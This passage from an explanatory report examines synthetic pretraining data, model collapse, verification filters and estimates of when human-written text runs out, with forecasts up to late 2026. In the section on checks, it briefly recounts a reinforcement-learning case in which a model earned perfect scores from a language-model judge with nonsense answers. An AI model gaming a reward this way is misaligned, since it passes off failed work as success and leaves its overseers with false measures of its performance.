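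Rephrased text alone was no better than web pages alone. But when the data budget was large, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster. Textbooks alone did notably worse than web pages. A mixture with one third textbooks did better than web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens, while one with two thirds textbooks remained worse.

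A finer search put the best share of rephrased text at around 30%. That figure is approximate because the search included 20% and 50% but nothing in between. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

The web pages were unfiltered, so some of the speed-up may come from cleaning up bad pages, which a good filter might also do. The experiment also covered only one generation of training on synthetic data, so it doesn't show what happens over repeated generations. Kang and colleagues conclude that the textbook mixtures fit the predictions of model collapse, but their one-third mixture eventually beat the web pages, so that conclusion holds only for the mixtures with a larger share of textbook text.

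The Hugging Face experiments used a different yardstick. Niklaus and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks. The best ordinary web dataset scored 13.77. The high-quality web pages that served as raw material for the rewrites scored 11.82, and the rewrites did better than the pages they came from:

| Format of the rewritten pages | Rewrites only | Half rewrites, half web pages |
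|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Adding human pages clearly helped three of the formats. For maths problems, the difference was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. In a separate test, every mix with a synthetic share from 10% to 90% beat the best web dataset, and performance peaked between 60% and 80%.

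That peak is about twice the share Kang and colleagues recommend, and much of the gap is probably due to the different measures used. Test loss on varied text depends on broad coverage of the language, while benchmark scores depend on answering questions, and the rewritten pages contain many questions with answers. The table format added 18.72 points on a reading-comprehension test but scored only 7.66 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, against 9.25 for the best web dataset. A developer who wants a broadly capable model therefore shouldn't treat the 60–80% range as a general optimum.

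Both projects report better results from rephrasing existing text than from writing new text from scratch. In the Hugging Face comparison, two existing datasets of rephrased pages scored about 13.5, while Cosmopedia, a collection of generated textbooks, blog posts and stories, scored 10.33. *BeyondWeb* (2025), by the data company DatologyAI, reports that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on its rephrased text outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of Cosmopedia. Kang and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence because it used the same model to generate all the text, whereas different models wrote these datasets and DatologyAI has a commercial interest in the result.

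None of this refutes Karpathy, who proposed having a model think about the same page over many rounds but doubted that it would work. That is harder than what Niklaus and colleagues did. They state that they always rephrased existing pages and did not simply sample many times from a model with a fixed prompt. Their final dataset contains 1.35 billion rewrites in four formats, or roughly 340 million pages with four rewrites each.

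### Where new information comes from

Text that a model generates from a fixed prompt depends only on the model's weights and on random numbers, so it can't contain more information about the world than the weights do. This follows from the data processing inequality. Such text can still be useful, since it may present what the model has learned in a form that is easier to learn from. But adding to what the model has learned requires information from outside the model.

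The simplest outside source is a different page of human text in each prompt. The entropy of the output is then its entropy given the page, plus the information it carries about the page. Even if a model gave only one possible answer per page, a million pages with a million different answers would yield about 20 bits. This may be why larger generators helped so little in the rephrasing experiments, since a generator that gets its facts from the page mainly has to rewrite them competently. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter generator beat one with 3 billion, but that a 70-billion one was no better and sometimes worse. Niklaus and colleagues saw almost no gain beyond 1 billion parameters for most formats.

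Developers can also vary the instructions. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the chip company NVIDIA that draws attributes, such as the intended audience, from distributions the user chooses and inserts them into the prompt. This spreads the output over more of what the model can already produce, but a randomly chosen audience doesn't add new facts the way a new page does.

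A stronger teacher model is another source, because its outputs contain information the student lacks, even if they vary less than human writing. After pretraining its small model SmolLM3, Hugging Face trained it almost entirely on data from stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1. Distillation can't do the same for the strongest model, which has no better teacher. Hugging Face therefore considers closed loops unrealistic in ordinary practice, and says the real concern is leading models that generate training data for each other in isolation.

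Models of similar strength might still help each other if they have learned different things. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed dataset among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models and retrained them on their pooled output for ten rounds, measuring collapse as rising perplexity. A single model did best over the first few rounds, but four models had the lowest average perplexity over all ten. With 16 models, perplexity started high and then improved. But each of the 16 trained on only a sixteenth of the data per round, and taking fewer training steps could by itself slow the damage. The experiment doesn't separate that effect from the benefit of diversity.

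### What an outside check can add

The remaining source is a check on the output. The model writes many candidate answers, a program tests them, and only those that pass enter the training set. For code, the check can be a set of tests with known results. For mathematics, it can be a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof.

The check adds information the model didn't have, namely which of its answers are right. If a fraction p of the candidates pass, the selection contributes log₂(1/p) bits per accepted answer. A problem the model always solves contributes nothing, while one it solves once in a thousand attempts contributes about 10 bits. Karpathy's automated research, which he described on No Priors, works in a similar way. An agent proposed changes to the training of a small language model, ran the experiments overnight and kept the changes that improved a fixed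 metric. It found settings he had missed after two decades of doing this by hand.

How much a check helps depends on how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a share a of the candidates are correct, and the check passes a share s of the correct ones and f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

a·s / (a·s + (1 − a)·f)

If 30% of the candidate answers are correct, a check that passes 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones raises the correct share to 79% of accepted answers. A check that passes 90% of both leaves the share at 30%. An imperfect check can therefore be valuable. This fits the principle, for which Greco and colleagues cite Feng, Kempe and colleagues, that useful synthetic data depends on verifying its correctness and quality.

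Whether curated synthetic data can improve models round after round is less certain. Pablo Villalobos of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, raised the possibility of such a "virtuous circle" in Communications of the ACM (2025), but wasn't sure it could work. A study of code models gives a discouraging answer for weak checks. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, put four models through five rounds of training on their own programs. They compared no review with two kinds of filter. External filters tested whether a program compiled, or whether it was long enough and not too repetitive. In self-review, the model scored its own programs and kept the top quarter. "Collapse" in this study means a falling share of programming problems solved. These are the results on HumanEval+, a standard test, with the best filter of each kind:

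| Model | Start | No review | External filter | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended far below its starting point. Song and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that stable training of this kind requires external verification. Self-review finished ahead in three of the four models on this test, and no filter checked whether a program gave the right answer. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile filter raised the share of accepted programs that ran from 33% to 90%, but a program that runs can still be wrong. In the formula, f was too close to s. The result is compatible with the principle that Greco and colleagues cite, and a fair test of that principle would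 repeat the five rounds with a filter that checks the programs' answers.

Self-review has a weakness, according to Song and colleagues' theory. A filter changes the probability of a program c from p(c) to p(c)·r(c)/Z, where r(c) is the chance that c is accepted and Z is the overall acceptance rate. If the model comes to rate all its likely programs equally, r(c) is a constant equal to Z, so the two cancel and the filter does nothing. In the clearest case, acceptance scores rose while the programs got worse.

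Using a separate model as the judge is not necessarily safer. Karpathy told Patel about a case of reinforcement learning in which a language model graded solutions to maths problems. The rewards suddenly became perfect because the judge was giving 100% to nonsense solutions that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh". Program tests and proof checkers are harder to fool, though tests can miss errors.

Even a perfect check for correctness doesn't restore variety, because it can only remove answers. If a model solves every problem in the same way, the accepted solutions will be just as uniform. The check does let developers sample at a higher temperature, which produces more varied answers, since it will discard the extra mistakes. No such check exists for reflections on a book chapter, so a human or a model has to judge whether the tenth one contains a new thought.

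## The data wall in forecasts of AI progress

The data wall is the point at which the supply of usable human-written text limits further growth in training data. The argument that it will slow AI progress has three steps: human text runs out, synthetic data can't replace it, and nothing else makes up for the shortage. Model collapse supports only the second step. Forecasters who cite it usually mean the rising error that occurs when each model trains only on the previous model's output. That error stays bounded if developers keep the human data in the training set.

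### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate of the supply of human text for Epoch AI in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), and revised it heavily in 2024. The revision starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. The full calculation allows for uncertainty in each figure and gives 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

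Villalobos and colleagues judge that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of quality. They then multiply this amount by three to five, because a model can learn from the same text more than once. Epoch AI puts the resulting "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. This figure counts repeats, so it implies about 60 to 100 trillion distinct tokens.

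The largest training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. Epoch combined that trend with a projection based on computing power and estimated an 80% chance that developers would be using the whole effective stock at some point between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

### What the stock can support

Training a model takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a run with N parameters and D tokens needs compute of C ≈ 6·N·D. Compute-optimal training, which gets the best performance from a fixed amount of compute, uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting N = D/20 gives

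C ≈ 0.3 · D²

Compute-optimal training on 300 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁸ operations. Epoch's figure is 5 × 10²⁸, which corresponds to about 400 trillion tokens, the point where it projects that demand for data will meet supply. Compute grows with the square of the data, so using 100 times the compute requires only 10 times the data.

By the same relation, doubling the supply of text supports four times the compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so at that rate a doubling would delay the data wall by only about ten months.

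The stock runs out sooner if developers overtrain, which means training a smaller model on more text so that it is cheaper to run afterwards. The last column below shows how much text a training run of 10²⁷ operations would need. That is roughly the size of the run behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to New York Times figures cited in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026).

| Tokens per parameter | Compute that uses up 300 trillion tokens | Epoch's date for this | Tokens needed for 10²⁷ operations |
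|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal) | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2028 | 58 trillion |
| 100 (overtrained 5 times) | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2027 | 129 trillion |
| 2,000 (overtrained 100 times) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2025 | 577 trillion |

Reaching the limit wouldn't stop progress immediately. Developers could keep enlarging the model while the dataset stayed fixed. Epoch estimates that this would bring gains equivalent to up to another hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off.

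### Repeated passes and the failed forecast for 2024

The original 2022 paper predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2024. It assumed that good training data was about half web text and half curated material such as books and scientific papers, which put the supply at about 10 trillion tokens. Later research found that carefully filtered web text can outperform curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. Other work found that models can train on the same data several times with little loss in performance, which raised it by another factor of two to five. The forecast failed mainly because it underestimated how much existing text developers could use.

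Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how quickly repetition loses its value. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and compared them with models of the same size that saw only fresh text. Suppose a model trains on D tokens in total, of which U are distinct, and reaches the same loss as it would on U* fresh tokens. Then each repeated token is worth this fraction of a fresh one:

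η = (U* − U) / (D − U)

On the second pass, a repeated token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to one half after four or five passes at 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300. At an average value of one half, five passes over 100 trillion distinct tokens would be worth 100 + 0.5 × 400 = 300 trillion fresh tokens. Epoch's multiplier of three to five looks reasonable on this evidence, although the models tested were tiny by current standards.

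Training on the same text too many times makes a model worse. For R passes, the extra loss over fresh data grew roughly in proportion to (R − 1)·N/U, where N is the number of parameters and U is the amount of unique text. Repeating the same text therefore harms a bigger model more. In a separate set of runs on a fixed corpus, the best number of passes fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. Beyond a certain point, extra compute raised the predicted loss however Chai and Xiong divided it between model size and passes.

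A better training recipe can move that point. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) at Stanford tested how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of web text but unlimited compute. They used up to 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty on large weights that discourages a model from memorising its data, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the standard recipe, which already includes repeated passes, would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach on 100 million tokens in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*. Perplexity was 14% lower than with earlier recipes, and the loss kept falling as they added compute.

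Kim and colleagues' projections suggest that their gain persists with more data, but they measured it on 200 million tokens, less than a 50,000th of a modern training set. If the whole gain carried over to that scale, the existing stock of text would support about 27 times as much compute, which is two years of growth at fivefold a year.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and closed social platforms could raise the total to 3 quadrillion tokens and delay the bottleneck by about a year and a half, but using them would seriously violate users' privacy. Paying people to write is hardly practical, because ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce only about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Synthetic text is far cheaper, and OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or 36.5 trillion a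 year. Developers can therefore make plenty of it, but it is uncertain what a model can learn from it.

### How much of the web AI has written

Some of that output ends up on the web, where crawlers collect it along with human text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured the share for the Pew Research Center. They took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. In the samples from 2026, the share was 9.4% on .com domains, compared with about 1% on .edu and .gov domains.

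The researchers used Open Pangram, a detection model that scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and counted every page that scored at least 0.2. The 10% therefore includes pages that a person wrote and an AI then edited. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and Pew Research Center treats most of those as false alarms. If that error rate still holds, false alarms make up about one percentage point of the 10%.

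As a check, the researchers ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's more accurate commercial detector. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages. Their kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.61, which implies that they would have agreed on about 90% of pages by chance, because most pages are plainly human. The overall shares were close, so the trend is more reliable than the classification of any single page.

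The 35% figure is less reliable because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages aren't a random sample of the web. A separate study by Dolezal and colleagues, which Pew cites, used the Internet Archive and a different method and also found AI-generated or AI-assisted text on 35% of newly published websites.

AI-generated text on the web has surprisingly little effect on the size of the stock of human text. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that text on the indexed web grows by at most 10% a year. Even if AI wrote all of that growth, four years without new human text would leave the stock about a third smaller than at 10% growth, and demand for training text was growing fast enough to cover that difference in about five months. The bigger difficulty for developers is sorting new pages from old. They can keep their earlier crawls, but for recent events and new subjects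 they have to use pages from a web where AI text is common.

### What forecasters expected

In Epoch's paper, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that human text couldn't sustain scaling beyond this decade, but that developers would probably adopt other data sources before then. They cited model collapse as one reason to doubt synthetic data, but also noted good results in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the output. In its summary, Epoch listed synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning as the likely ways forward, and said "we expect such efforts to succeed" because scarcity would draw money into them. The press coverage was gloomier. Fortune (2024) quoted one of the researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, as saying that a shortage of data would create a "serious bottleneck". In 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put the chance that insufficient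 data would stall scaling at 10%.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, thought the wall was much closer. In "Situational Awareness", a book-length essay from June 2024, Aschenbrenner (2024) called artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "strikingly plausible", based largely on extending trends in compute and algorithms. According to *Situational awareness summarized part 1*, he believed Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens were already close to all the useful text on the internet, and he treated the data wall as one of two main threats to his forecast. For AGI to arrive by 2027, developers would therefore have to get past the wall within about three years. Epoch's estimate of the distinct usable text is at least four times his.

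In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that the field had reached "peak data". In CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he argues that pretraining as people know it will end because compute keeps growing but "we have but one internet". He was predicting a change of method, though people often quote him as forecasting stagnation. According to a news report that Low (2024) reposted, he said existing data could still take AI further. McKay, in *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods*, reports that he expected systems that reason and act more independently to come next.

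In October 2025, Karpathy estimated that AGI was about a decade away, more because models lacked abilities such as learning continually from experience than because of the supply of text. He saw the uniformity of model output as one of several obstacles that he expected researchers to work through.

Other writers predicted a slowdown. Data Stewards' *AI summer data winter* argues that rapid gains in capability may be approaching a "structural ceiling" because data is running out. *The Data Wall is Important*, a forum post, objects to extending straight-line trends when one of the inputs behind them is running short, though its author still expected large economic effects from models at the level of GPT-4. The forum user who shared Beren's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* expected data to run out between 2028 and 2031 and progress to slow after that.

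These three rely on human text running out. In October 2026, China's *Science and Technology Daily* published a warning based on model collapse. In *大模型竞争进入下半场* ("Competition among large models enters its second half"), the reporter 姚 (2026) repeats Epoch's dates and adds that AI text is polluting the web. The article predicts that repeated training on the mixture of human and AI text will compound factual and logical errors until models drift away from reality. It proposes expert-made data as the solution, which several of the companies it describes sell. Its prediction assumes that developers train on the mixture without filtering it or giving more weight to older human text.

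### The record to December 2026

AI progress has sped up since these debates began. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, and in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, above that trend. Epoch AI (2026) attributes much of the acceleration during 2025 to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

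Most forecasters underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with results and found that the public and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record at predicting world events, underestimated it the most. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Forecasters did better in an earlier comparison, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* It found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right (40%, against 40.7%), while the forecasts for computer use and cybersecurity were too low.

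A program can check answers to FrontierMath problems and to many of the programming tasks on which progress has been fastest. The record of progress is weaker evidence about writing or judgement, where developers can't filter synthetic data as reliably.

Pretraining seemed to have stalled for part of 2025. Many people found OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointing, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* noted that GPT-5 then broke the pattern of each generation being about a hundred times larger than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes this to OpenAI's turn to post-training, including reinforcement learning, rather than to a shortage of text, which could also have explained it. It adds that market pressure left OpenAI no time to scale up post-training further. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and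 GPT-6 Astra did, at nearly 10²⁷ operations.

Developers have also put synthetic data into pretraining on a large scale. Tramel (2026), in *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, collects what the makers of open models disclosed up to February 2026:

| Model | Released | Training tokens | Synthetic tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | none from other language models |
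| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | December 2024 | 10 trillion | about 5.5 trillion |
| Trinity Large (Arcee) | November 2025 | 17 trillion | over 8 trillion |
| Nemotron-3 Nano (NVIDIA) | December 2025 | 25 trillion | about 2.5 trillion |

These models show that developers can train on trillions of synthetic tokens without the breakdown that the starkest accounts of collapse describe. Nobody published matching models trained without the synthetic data, so it is unclear how much that data contributed. The synthetic share is unknown for most models in the tracker, and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear in it.

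Progress on this scale rules out a general halt so far, but it shows little about how much pretraining text is left. Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to score answers, so its gains can continue while web text runs short. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an analysis on Dwarkesh Patel's website, attributes much of the progress of the past two years to reinforcement learning. Its experiments used small models to compare training methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. But most of those datasets were selected from the same Common Crawl archive, and developers can improve their selection from a fixed archive only up to a point. The analysis didn't test whether synthetic data can provide further gains beyond that point.

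Disclosed dataset sizes suggest that the supply of training data is growing more slowly. If training sets had kept growing 2.4 times a year from Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens, the largest would have reached about 60 trillion by February 2026. The largest in Tramel's tracker is the 40 trillion used for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025. Closed developers may well use more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* estimates that leading models are overtrained by up to 100 times. At 100 times, pretraining with 10²⁷ operations would take 577 trillion tokens, more than Epoch's effective stock. Any such run must already rely heavily on synthetic text or repeat data more than Epoch allowed for.

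A compute-optimal run of the same size needs only 58 trillion tokens, which is close to the lower estimate of distinct human text but well within the effective stock. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, such runs will reach Epoch's limit of 5 × 10²⁸ operations around early 2029.
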